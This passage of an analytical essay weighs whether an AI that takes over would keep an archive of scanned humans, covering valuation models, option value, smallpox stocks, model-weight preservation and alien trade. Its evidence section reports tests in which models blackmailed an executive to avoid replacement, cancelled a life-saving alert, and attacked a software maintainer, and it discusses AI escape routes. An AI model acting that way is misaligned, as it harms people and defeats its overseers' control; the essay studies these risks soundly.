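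The essay is about AIs with no fondness for anything that lives on Earth. Yudkowsky allows that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, and that an AI that wanted to keep humans would not need a large solar system to do so, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An archive that drew 60 watts would use a share of the Sun's output equivalent to about three hundred-trillionths of a dollar of Arnault's fortune. An AI with no interest in the archive would still have no reason to give it even that much power. The essay therefore refutes the argument from the size of the solar system but, as one commenter complained, does not address Christiano's argument that the AI might care a little.

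A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* challenged that argument. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will fill the pantry with only peaches, not one percent apples, unless they want variety. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet always find something better to do with the resources humans would use. If saving the Earth means losing one galaxy in a billion, the AI still loses a hundred billion stars. The commenter concluded that slight caring is not enough by default, and that an AI would need some extra feature, such as a taste for variety, to give humans anything.

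Greenblatt answered that by a small motivation he meant that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, and would still do so after learning that it was extremely rich. He considered this kind of caring natural because people often show it. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He called the attitude in the peach example a slight preference and agreed that it would not save anyone.

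The commenter was not persuaded. They thought that giving each concern a relative share described some human behaviour well, along with minds that work like a parliament of competing parts, but was a poor fit for an AI shaped by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale, because the same insensitivity would damage its abilities elsewhere.

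The peach example leaves out how light an archive is. A peach and an apple take up about the same room in the pantry and sell for similar prices, so a shopper has no reason to choose the one they like less. An archive weighs only 130 kilograms, and the AI needs only one. Even an AI that counts everything in absolute terms would keep the archive if it valued it more than 130 kilograms of whatever it likes best. For example, it would store an archive it valued as much as a tonne of paperclips, but not one it valued as much as ten kilograms of them.

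### Three ways of valuing the same archive

Whether a slight concern for humans is enough depends on how much a loss matters to the AI as it gains resources. Let *M* be the mass, in kilograms, that the AI can devote to its main goal, and let *A* be 1 if the archive exists and 0 if it does not. Three simple AIs would decide as follows.

**Linear:** U = M + vA. Every kilogram is worth as much as the last, and the archive is worth a fixed *v* kilograms.

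If an AI has diminishing returns to resources, its utility could be modeled as U = ln M + wA, where M is the resources it has and wA is the value it places on humans. Each doubling of M adds the same amount of utility, so the AI cares about what fraction of its resources it loses, rather than the absolute amount.

In the **fixed share** case, the AI sets aside a share *s* of everything it has to act on its concern for humans, and divides the rest among its other goals.

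To make the comparison fair, suppose that all three AIs care equally at first, so that each would give up at most a billionth of the Earth's mass for the archive if the Earth were all it would ever own. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so *v* is 6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and *w* and *s* are both one billionth.

Now suppose the AI expects to gain the reachable universe. At Ord's rate of loss, that is about 15 billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion Sun-sized stars, their total mass is about 3 × 10⁵¹ kilograms. A day's delay would lose about 800 million stars, or 1.6 × 10³⁹ kilograms.

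| How the AI values resources | Most it would give up for the archive | If the archive takes 130 kg | If the archive takes a day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 × 10¹⁵ kg | Keeps it | Does not make it |
| Diminishing returns | A billionth of everything, about 3 × 10⁴² kg | Keeps it | Makes it |
| Fixed share | A billionth of everything, about 3 × 10⁴² kg | Keeps it | Makes it |

The linear AI would accept a delay of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, while the other two would accept about five years. All three would keep snapshots of people they had already simulated, because those need only storage. The linear AI would scan living people only if it could do so without delaying its expansion.

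Once the archive exists, the AI with diminishing returns has what it wanted and devotes no more resources to humans. The AI with a fixed share still has nearly all of its billionth, about 15 galaxies, and has to find another use for it that counts as concern for humans.

A fixed share can also be too small. One of Greenblatt's commenters suggested that an AI might care about a nearly endless list of other things as much as it cares about humans. Delaying by a day would lose about one part in 2 trillion of the reachable universe. If the AI divided everything equally among more than 2 trillion concerns, humanity's share would not cover even one day's delay, though it would still cover the 130 kilograms.

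An AI might combine these attitudes. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a goal with perhaps a hundred pieces, at least one of which will cover so much of the world that the AI can always do a little better by spending one more unit of energy. If its returns on that piece are linear, the AI might refuse to wait a day because it would lose 800 million stars, even if it has diminishing returns on the other 99 pieces.

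But an AI could want every last bit of energy without valuing resources linearly. The logarithm of *M* also keeps rising as *M* grows, so an AI with diminishing returns would enclose the Sun too, even though it would care less about each additional star. Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would keep taking resources therefore doesn't show that it would refuse to give up a trillionth of them.

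The commenter who mentioned peaches also raised a difficulty about long plans. Suppose the AI chooses somewhat randomly, picking better options more often but not always. A slight liking for humans may then show up when someone asks it for a quick choice but disappear in a plan with many steps, because each step gives the AI another chance to pick something it likes more. For example, if the AI has a 99 percent chance of keeping an archive each time it reviews it, the archive has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred reviews. An AI that chose consistently would make the same decision at every review unless its situation or values changed.

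### Whether the AI would want these people

Soares's other objection is about what the AI cares about, assuming it cares at all. In a Twitter reply to Greenblatt, which a commenter copied under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he predicted that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people would not be the best way to satisfy them. If existing people were the best way, he added, the result probably wouldn't be pretty.

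A parable in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* shows what he has in mind. Two engineers reassure each other that their AI will have complex values. The AI becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform dances that satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets speak alike, so the values are indeed complex, but nobody is there to enjoy the show. The website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book reprints the story in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

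*Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to expect such distortion. Human kindness is a by-product of evolution selecting for reproduction, and it depends on many particular details. A very different mind would differ in those details, and humans would probably not recognise the result as niceness. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued more simply that if a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet, a crude imitation could satisfy an AI's wish for humans.

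Christiano replied that kindness usually means wanting actual creatures to get what they want. People who care about cows, for example, would not be content to replace them with some improved cow-shaped object. And if a creature plainly hates the help someone gives it, that person normally tries something else. Christiano therefore thought that even an AI without exactly the right form of kindness could avoid doing anything its beneficiaries considered as bad as death.

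Soares doubted that even humans are kind in this sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien species and could grant its wishes, they would instead teach the aliens the meaning of friendship. He also asked what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether the AI would let the baby grow up. An AI could grant people's wishes one by one and leave them in a situation they would never have chosen. Soares moved a little towards Christiano's view, allowing at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

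Greenblatt defended a similar concern, which he described as respect for the actual preferences of existing intelligent agents. He thought a small amount of it was reasonably likely to appear even if developers did only the alignment work they needed for commercial reasons. A critic replied that this is a very narrow target among possible minds, and that anyone who could expect an AI to hit it would have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt answered that humans hit the target to some extent, however narrow it is. That is a fair reply, but like Christiano's argument, it relies on humans as its only example.

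Greenblatt thinks training is unlikely to leave an AI wanting to harm humans, partly because on reflection the AI would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the humans now alive. The same reflection could remove a friendly preference about them, which makes it harder to argue that a slight concern would be enough. Respect for existing agents in general might survive, since it doesn't single out humans, but a fondness for humans in particular might well turn into a fondness for something the AI considered better.

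Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, pressed this point against Christiano. He expected the idea of caring about whoever happens to exist to stop making sense once a powerful mind examined it closely. In his analogy, someone from an earlier age might be shocked that later people give nothing to the gods in the sky, but later people give nothing because they no longer believe those gods exist, not because they have become callous. Christiano doubted that people who reflected for a long time would lose 99 percent of their kindness to existing creatures.

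Storage weakens the imitation objection in one way. Much of what Soares fears happens when an AI acts on living people, by granting their wishes or trying to improve them. A stored snapshot doesn't change, so the AI can keep it without understanding what a good life is for that person, and can put off deciding how to treat them. The AI could also keep an archive while using the Earth for almost anything else, including odd purposes that would kill everyone living there.

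The AI must decide whether to scan humans early, before it has had time to reflect fully on its values. A slight concern for people might last long enough for the AI to scan and store them all. If the AI lost that concern after further reflection, it would need another reason to keep the copies, since deleting them takes almost no energy.

Storage makes the objection stronger in another way. An AI that wants human-like things that dance, talk or approve needs them running, so it gains nothing from an inert record, except perhaps material for making better ones. An AI that simply wants humanity not to vanish could be satisfied with everyone's genome and a few thousand snapshots, much as conservationists save a species by keeping seeds or a breeding population and letting most of the individuals die. Only concern for particular people gives an AI a reason to record all 8 billion of them. Soares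 thinks that kind of concern is unlikely, while Christiano and Greenblatt think it is fairly natural.

### Evidence from current models

Tests of current AIs give some evidence about whether training produces concern for people. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of 16 models that were given control of email accounts in fictional companies. In one scenario, which the researchers called extremely contrived, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. In another scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was in a test.

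*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), adds that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

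The model could often recognise the harm when asked about it, yet it attacked anyway. This counts against treating an AI's kind words as a sign that it will act kindly. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may be partly due to that suspicion.

These tests do not measure slight concern, because the model had to give up a large part of its task, or accept its own replacement, to spare someone. An AI that cared only slightly about people would fail such a test but might still spend a trillionth of its resources on saving them. To detect such a weak preference, researchers would have to give a model the chance to protect someone at almost no loss to its goal, and make sure it was not simply acting as its trainers wanted.

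Even a clear result might not carry over to a superintelligence. Current models learn from human writing and are then trained to give considerate answers, so it is unsurprising that they show some kindness. One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agreed that kindness is among language models' many motives. But the commenter gave about even odds that a more capable system built from them would, after reasoning about its goals, effectively maximise whichever motive was strongest. A weak concern for humans could then vanish, however reliably the earlier model had shown it. Likewise, a model that attacks a stranger today might have successors with different training and motives.

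## What stored humans could teach the AI

An AI with no concern for people might still store copies of them for the information they contain, since knowledge helps with nearly any goal. A brain holds decades of memories, skills and habits of judgement, and anything the AI hasn't copied is lost once the brain decays. The AI can't foresee everything it will want to know over the next billion years, and storage takes almost none of its resources, so it could keep the copies in case they become useful.

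Turchin, addressing AIs directly, argues that an AI's picture of the world will change while it is still learning, so it shouldn't trust its current opinion of how useful humans are. He advises it to postpone every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or explored the whole universe.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, economists worked out the logic of such choices for land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that a planner could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, but a planner who waits can still develop the land after learning what the wilderness is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who compares only the average benefits expected today will develop too often. The planner should also credit preservation with its option value, which is what the planner gains by being able to act on the later information. This value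 exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that replacing each uncertain outcome with its average biases the decision towards the irreversible choice.

Suppose an AI already holds an archive of human copies, and keeping it for one more period takes 1 unit of resources. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the data will matter to the AI's goal. If it does, running and studying the copies will take 1,000 units and bring in 100,000. By the next period the AI will know whether the data matters.

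An AI that had to choose today between studying the archive and deleting it would expect this from the study:

**0.001 × 100,000 − 1,000 = −900**

It would delete the archive. An AI that can wait spends 1 unit on storage and studies the copies only if it learns that they matter:

**0.001 × (100,000 − 1,000) − 1 = 98**

The archive is the same in both cases, but waiting is worth more because the AI avoids a useless study 999 times out of 1,000. Keeping the archive is no longer worthwhile when the chance of using it falls below 1 in 99,000.

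That chance should fall over time if no use appears. Suppose each period of research has an even chance of revealing a use if there is one. Each period that reveals nothing then roughly halves the AI's estimate of the chance that a use exists. With the same figures, the AI would keep the archive for six periods and delete it if it had still found nothing. If storage took a thousandth of the resources, the AI would keep the archive only about ten periods longer, though a period might last a million years. An AI with no other motive would therefore delete the archive once it was nearly certain that it had nothing left to learn from humans.

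Under realistic storage assumptions, an archive of humans needs only a tiny chance of being useful to be worth keeping. The compressed archive weighs about 130 kilograms, and the reachable universe contains about 3 × 10⁵¹ kilograms. A chance of one in 10⁴⁰ that the archive would make the AI a billionth more successful would be enough to justify the mass. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and the same reasoning would also justify keeping a record of every beetle. Turchin concedes that an AI might ignore such arguments, but he answers that some of the uses he has in mind are not improbable.

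Even an AI that took small chances seriously would have to rank the things it could store. While memory is scarce, snapshots compete with the AI's own research data and with surveys of other planets, so they have to be more promising than whatever else would fill the same space.

### Turchin's asymmetry

Arguments from small chances often cancel out. Stored humans might someday help the AI, but they might also harm it. Turchin replies that only deletion is irreversible, since an AI that keeps people can still delete them later if it finds a reason to. He adds that the AI can make the risk of keeping them as low as it likes.

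Turchin also points out that judging the worth of humans takes computing power. A young AI would have to model the universe and the other minds in it to be sure it had no use for people. He thinks it might save resources by sparing humans and postponing the question until it is the size of a galaxy. This argument is more convincing for an archive than for living people, who would need land and supervision in the meantime.

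The asymmetry holds for snapshots that already exist but is weaker for people the AI has yet to scan. Turchin says that sparing humanity only requires the AI to do nothing, but an archive requires it to build scanners and use them before the brains decay. At Ord's rate, each day of delay also puts about 5 parts in 10 trillion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. The AI therefore has to weigh that loss against losing the unscanned brains for good.

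The snapshots can justify some delay even if they are unlikely to be useful. If they have a one-in-a-million chance of improving the AI's results by one part in a million, they are worth about two days of delay, which a secure and patient AI might well accept.

### What the AI might want to know

Turchin's main proposal is that an expanding AI could simulate human history many times to estimate what the alien AIs it may meet are like. Turchin thinks these simulations would be harder to run if the AI had destroyed humanity early on. Snapshots would let the AI check its simulations against real people. If a simulated general and a restored real one made different choices in the same crisis, the AI would know that its model of generals was wrong.

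Humans are only one species, however, and adding more of them does little to show what other species are like. Suppose the AI wants to estimate how reliably intelligent species keep their promises, on average, and it has snapshots of *n* humans. The uncertainty in its estimate is:

**variance = B + W/n**

B measures how much species differ from one another, and W measures how much individual humans do. If both equal 1, the variance is 2 with one stored human, 1.001 with a thousand, and almost exactly 1 with 8 billion. The AI could reduce B only by finding another intelligent species or developing a better theory of how minds evolve.

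An archive might also help explain why humans have never seen aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Perhaps life seldom begins, seldom becomes intelligent, or usually destroys itself. Stored brains could provide evidence mostly about self-destruction. For instance, the memories of officers who handled false nuclear alarms might show how close people came to war. The AI would learn more about how often life begins from rocks, genomes and other planets. Turchin recommends preserving the Earth itself for similar reasons, since it may be an unusual planet and nobody knows which information about it will prove critical.

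The AI might want to reconstruct its own origin. Its developers would remember which designs they rejected, what worried them and what they had meant the AI to want. Turchin tells AIs that their creators know the correct version of their goals, and that an AI that kills them will never learn it. But an AI could know exactly what its developers intended and not care. Their memories would still be useful to it, because how it came about is evidence of how other AIs come about. It would need only the few thousand people who built, funded, regulated or competed with it.

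Rerunning history seems to be the proposed use most likely to require copies of everyone. An AI that wanted to simulate how the years after the takeover would have gone without the takeover would ideally start from the whole population, since anyone might turn out to matter. To replay the twentieth century, it would also need the brain states of people who died long before they could be scanned. It would have to invent most of the people involved, guided by documents and survivors' memories.

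Even with copies of every real person, the AI could not replay events to find out what would have happened. Tiny errors in the starting conditions grow, so replays soon diverge from each other and from the original course of events. The AI could learn how often certain events occur across thousands of replays, but invented people with a realistic range of characters would serve almost as well for that.

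### How many originals the AI would need

An AI might study the snapshots, write down its conclusions and delete the originals, but those conclusions would cover only the questions it already had. It could not use a table of how people respond to threats to find out later how they learn music. If the AI keeps the archive because it does not know what it will need to ask, it would have to keep the full snapshots, using only lossless compression.

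Inventing people on demand is a more serious alternative. The idea came up in a comment on *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* (2024), a LessWrong post by mako yass about whether humans should store dangerous AIs. Many short-lived, repetitive agents might appear and vanish while an AI is being trained, and the commenter thought it could be more efficient to learn how they vary and generate random examples later than to save each one. A superintelligence could do the same with humans, and might need only a few snapshots, or none, to generate any number of plausible people.

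But a generator reproduces only the patterns that the AI has noticed. To check whether it has missed any, the AI must compare its invented people with real ones that it did not use to build the generator. If it deletes all the originals, it can no longer make this comparison. This is a good reason to keep some real snapshots, but it doesn't justify keeping billions.

If a fraction *f* of the population has a trait, a random sample of *n* people will miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to samples of different sizes, with 1 petabyte of storage per person. Its delay figures are based on the assumption that scanning all 8 billion people would take 1 percent of the AI's investment for 30 days and that smaller samples would take proportionately less.

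| People scanned | Chance of including a one-in-a-thousand trait | Chance of including a one-in-a-million trait | Mass of the archive | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% | 0.16 grams | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 million | Almost certain | 95% | 49 grams | 10 seconds |
| 8 billion | Certain | Certain | 130 kilograms | 7 hours |

The delays exclude the time needed to design the first scanner, which is the same whether the AI scans one person or everyone. Scanning 8 billion people instead of 3 million takes more than 2,600 times as much work, and the AI gains only traits rarer than about one in a million. A sensible AI would do better still by selecting people deliberately instead of at random. It could pick speakers of every language, people with rare conditions and people who had made important decisions.

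Individual memories are an exception, because some are held by only one or two people. If two people never told anyone about a conversation they had, a sample that leaves out both of them loses it. An AI that valued every fact about the past would have a reason to scan everyone. But few private conversations bear on what aliens are like or how AIs arise, and witnesses' memories of public events overlap heavily.

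What the AI could learn from living people would therefore justify storing between a few thousand and a few million of them. If it chose 3 million at random, each person would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being stored. The AI might well keep the genomes of the rest, which would give it a memory bank much like the one in *AI 2027*.

The same reasoning favours recording those few people in great detail. To learn how people make decisions, the AI needs their full functional states, and it could also keep the raw data until it knew which details mattered. Uncompressed images of 10,000 brains would need about 390 kilograms of memory, only three times as much as compressed snapshots of the whole world.

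If the AI has already made snapshots of everyone, the sampling argument gives it much less reason to delete any. Cutting the archive from 8 billion people to 3 million would free about 130 kilograms of storage, and the AI would first have to decide whom to keep. It might do that while memory was scarce, but later the saving would hardly be worth the effort.

### The last smallpox virus

People have had to make a similar decision about whether to keep or destroy the smallpox virus, which killed up to 30 percent of those who caught it. After its eradication, two WHO-designated laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR near Novosibirsk, kept the remaining authorised stocks of the live virus. The stocks are small, destroying them would be easy, and they might be useful one day.

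In the 1990s, ten advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) all agreed that the danger of an accident or a biological attack outweighed the smallpox virus's value for research. As Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, they thought scientists had alternatives to the live virus, but advocates of keeping it disagreed. According to WHO, the member states decided in 1996 to destroy the stocks in June 1999.

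The member states did not carry out the decision. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), they asked for a major review of the research in 2007 and reaffirmed their earlier decisions in 2011. In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus. They plan to revisit the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The stocks have therefore been kept for more than 25 years after they were due to be destroyed, largely because each review found research worth finishing.

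This history suggests that decision-makers who can put off an irreversible act often will, even when what they are keeping is deadly. It also shows that storing something dangerous can require far more than shelf space. WHO inspects the repositories every two years, and its team spent five days at the Atlanta laboratory in the spring of 2026. An AI that feared its archive would likewise have to set aside resources for guarding and inspecting it.

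But the virus has survived for reasons that might not apply to an archive of humans. People who want to keep the virus can name specific uses, such as preparing for a new outbreak, and WHO's advisers gave those uses as their reason for keeping it. An AI might have only unknown future uses for its archive, which would be a weaker reason to keep it. Many governments also share the decision to destroy the virus, and the two that hold it could resist the rest. An AI that had taken over would not need anyone's agreement to delete its archive, so deadlock would be less likely to preserve it.

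A virus is also much easier to replace than a person. WHO's advisers noted in 2021 that one country's scientists had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its published genetic sequence before the country had reported any cases. The WHO-overseen research programme for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing about 90 smallpox samples. Once scientists have the sequences, destroying the virus is no longer fully irreversible, so keeping it loses much of its option value. A brain has no comparably short description, since a genome leaves out the person's memories.

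### Retired AI models

AI developers also have to choose whether to store or delete minds that might be dangerous. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it again. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it said it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and described the measure as small and low-cost. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI labs.

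The promise was still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six recently retired models that customers can no longer use, and says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. Anthropic still runs one older model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes. It did not promise to do the same for the rest. The cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number, so Anthropic stores many more than it runs. For the same reason, an AI might archive many people and run only a few.

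In a post, mako yass argues for storing even AIs that turn out to be misaligned. If developers delete such AIs, an AI that suspects it is misaligned gains nothing by confessing, and its best option may be to escape. If developers store it instead, they can reward it later, once they understand how much its cooperation was worth. This should work best on AIs that could get most of what they want from a small amount of resources, which humans could more easily provide. The AI must also not mind being switched off and restarted elsewhere.

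The post estimates that all the necessary conditions are fairly unlikely to hold. It still recommends storage, because storage takes almost no resources and produces interesting historical artefacts. Here a human applies the same reasoning as in the two-period example, that a small chance of a benefit justifies storage when the resources required are even smaller.

Others thought storage had greater drawbacks. One commenter warned that a stored copy makes escape easier, since an AI could build a helper that seizes power and then releases the original from the disk. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, imagined a model that had been in use for some time before anyone discovered it could help people make biological weapons. If the danger were severe enough, he argued, keeping the weights would be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. He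 concluded that Anthropic should not have made its promise. A reader suggested keeping such a model offline for researchers to study and setting a date for its permanent deletion.

The comparison with an archive of humans fails because the motives differ. Anthropic's reasons for preserving its models include users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare, neither of which would matter to an indifferent AI. Anthropic also hopes its promise will make models less likely to resist being replaced, which only makes sense while they can cause trouble. After a takeover, humans could do little to the AI, so it wouldn't need to win their cooperation by promising to store them. It might offer to scan people who surrendered during the takeover, but once it had won, it would no longer have a reason to keep its word.

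The model weights and the virus also existed before anyone had to decide whether to keep them. Training leaves the weights on a disk, and the virus was already in the freezers. So they are good comparisons for people an AI has already simulated or scanned, but poor ones for the billions it hasn't. Even with weights, Anthropic's promise doesn't cover every experimental model or every intermediate state of a training run, even though saving those would take little more than not erasing a file. A commenter on mako yass's post proposed storing snapshots from different stages of training, but wondered how many would be worth taking.

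## Whether other civilizations would pay for stored humans

An AI that had learned all it wanted from stored humans could still trade copies of them. If it spread out from Earth, its probes might meet those of another civilization hundreds of millions of years later. That civilization would control galaxies that the AI would never own. If it wanted humans, it could give the AI matter, or turn some of its own matter into whatever the AI values, in return for a copy of the archive. This would be causal trade, because the two sides meet and can send each other signals.

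Soares and Greenblatt disagree about how likely such a sale is. Soares called it plausible in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, but later described it on Twitter (as So8res) as "somewhat specific and narrow" and doubted that it deserved a probability above 50 percent. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt's hope rests mostly on trade, which also includes payments from civilizations that the AI never meets.

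For a sale to be worthwhile, the AI has to meet someone who wants humans and believes the data is genuine, and the payment has to be worth something to the AI after such a long wait. But an archive that weighs 130 kilograms can be worth keeping even if this is very unlikely.

### When the AI might meet someone

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how far off a meeting with another civilization is. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and keep new civilizations like ours from arising there.

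The model is meant to explain why we appeared so early. If life must pass *n* very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who evolves in empty space has to do so before then.

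They use the history of life on Earth to estimate *n*, the date of our own appearance to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, and the fact that we see none to estimate how fast they expand. If these civilizations spread slowly, we would probably see the huge regions they had altered. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive so soon after their light that few observers see them coming. Under these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

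| Scenario | 1 percent chance of a meeting within | 25 percent chance within | 75 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

These dates assume that grabby civilizations exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* shows that the probability of this depends heavily on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers in our position, there will almost certainly be many grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region a signal sent from here could reach. If we instead use the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random draw from civilizations like ours, we should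 be about 85 percent confident that there are none. That result reverses if planets around very long-lived stars can support advanced life. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right, so an AI might reasonably put the chance of a meeting anywhere from about 15 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The lack of visible civilizations may also be weaker evidence than Hanson and colleagues take it to be. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, and we would then have little chance of noticing them. Hanson and colleagues concede that they could not estimate the expansion speed if the changes a civilization made were too subtle to see. Civilizations we cannot see could therefore be closer, and expand more slowly, than the table suggests.

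### Patience and demand

Only an almost perfectly patient AI would store humans to sell to aliens if it had to wait 500 million years for payment. If it discounted the future by one part in a million per year, the payment's value would shrink by a factor of about 10²¹⁷ over that time. At one part in 100 million per year, the payment would keep about 0.7 percent of its value, and at one part in a billion, about 61 percent.

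The AI also needs a buyer for the humans it stores. One commenter under Soares's post suggested that aliens are likelier than the AI to want humans in a zoo because there are many aliens, and some might care even if most do not. If the AI borders ten civilizations and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wanting humans, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent.

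The chances that each civilization would pay may not be independent. Many of the aliens could be AIs that escaped their makers' control, and whatever removes kindness from one such AI might remove it from most of them. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought the chance of meeting an alien AI that cares about humans was tiny. Curiosity is probably more common than kindness. Humans would also be more informative to aliens than to the AI that was built by them. A civilization with data on ten intelligent species would learn something new about how species differ by studying an eleventh. But most of that information would come from the first few thousand people, so a curious buyer would have little reason to pay for 8 billion.

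### Forgeries and copies

Buyers would have to consider whether the archive was fake. A superintelligence that had deleted everyone could invent 8 billion people whose memories agreed with one another and with the surviving documents. It might have to simulate them in detail to do this well, and the buyer would then receive real minds, but not those of people who had lived on Earth. An accurate invention might satisfy a buyer who wanted to know how humans think, but it would be worthless to one who wanted to rescue the dead.

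The AI could give buyers less reason to suspect forgery by broadcasting a fingerprint of the archive soon after the takeover. The fingerprint would be a few dozen bytes, computed from the archive so that nobody could feasibly find different data to match them. The broadcast would reach the buyers before the probes did. The fingerprint would prove that the AI already had these exact snapshots when it had less computing power for inventing people. It would not prove that the snapshots came from brains, and the broadcast would reveal the AI's location to everyone in range. Preserved brains might be better evidence, since a buyer could examine the tissue.

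People whom the AI had only simulated would be the hardest to sell to a rescuer, because their snapshots are reconstructions.

Even genuine snapshots may fetch a low price, because selling a file does not use it up. The first buyer can make unlimited copies and offer them to its other neighbours. Once several sellers compete, the price falls towards the cost of copying, which is almost nothing. Distance would slow this down, because civilizations on opposite sides of the AI's territory might be a billion light years apart, and the AI could make a first sale to each before the other's copies arrived.

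A buyer would presumably ask to see some of the data before paying, and would then have a copy of whatever it saw. If the AI showed a few thousand people as a sample, a buyer motivated by curiosity might not need the rest. Civilizations that wanted to rescue the humans would have a different reason not to pay. If one of them bought the archive and gave the humans good lives, the others would get what they wanted without paying, so each would prefer to let another buy it.

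### The chance of a meeting that would justify an archive

Let *p* be the probability that the AI meets another civilization, and *q* the probability that at least one it meets wants humans, trusts the data and pays. P is the payment. The archive justifies itself if:

**p × (q × P − L₂) > (1 − p) × L₁**

L₁ is what the AI loses by making and keeping the archive if it is alone, and L₂ is what it loses if it has neighbours. The two can differ greatly. If scanning everyone delays the AI by seven hours, an AI with the reachable universe to itself loses about 250 million stars. If neighbours instead confine it to 10 million galaxies, which it fills in a billion years, it loses only about a million stars, because the delay lets the neighbours advance a few light hours further before the borders meet.

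Keeping snapshots that already exist would take far less mass, roughly 20 tonnes in total. Ten stores with error-correcting codes weigh about 2 tonnes. Rewriting them once a century for 500 million years, at a million times Landauer's limit, would use the energy from fusing about 16 tonnes of hydrogen. The table shows the lowest *p* that would justify each choice if *q* is 1 percent and the AI values every kilogram equally.

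| What the AI does | If a buyer pays one star | If a buyer pays a million stars | If a buyer pays a galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps snapshots it already has | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³⁵ |
| Scans 10,000 people | Never worthwhile | 3 percent | 1 in 3 million |
| Scans everyone | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 20 percent |

A patient AI should thus keep any snapshots it already has, even if a sale is very unlikely. Whether it should scan everyone is much less clear, even if a buyer would give a whole galaxy in exchange. Scanning would be worthwhile if the AI were nearly certain that it had neighbours, but not if it put the chance at 15 percent.

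A buyer with 10 million galaxies that offered one for the archive would give up only a ten-millionth of its territory, a smaller share than Christiano expects humans would give to protect weak creatures. But the buyer could offer far less, because the AI will already have made the archive by the time they meet and would gain from any offer worth more than the effort of sending a copy. A buyer that bargained hard could offer one asteroid. An AI that foresaw this would not have scanned anyone for the sake of the sale.

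A civilization that wanted AIs across the universe to save their makers would therefore do better to be known for paying generously. But a generous payment at the time of sale can't change what the AI did half a billion years earlier. Whether the buyer should pay anyway depends on its decision theory, which I cover below when I discuss partners who never meet.

### Buyers with different wishes

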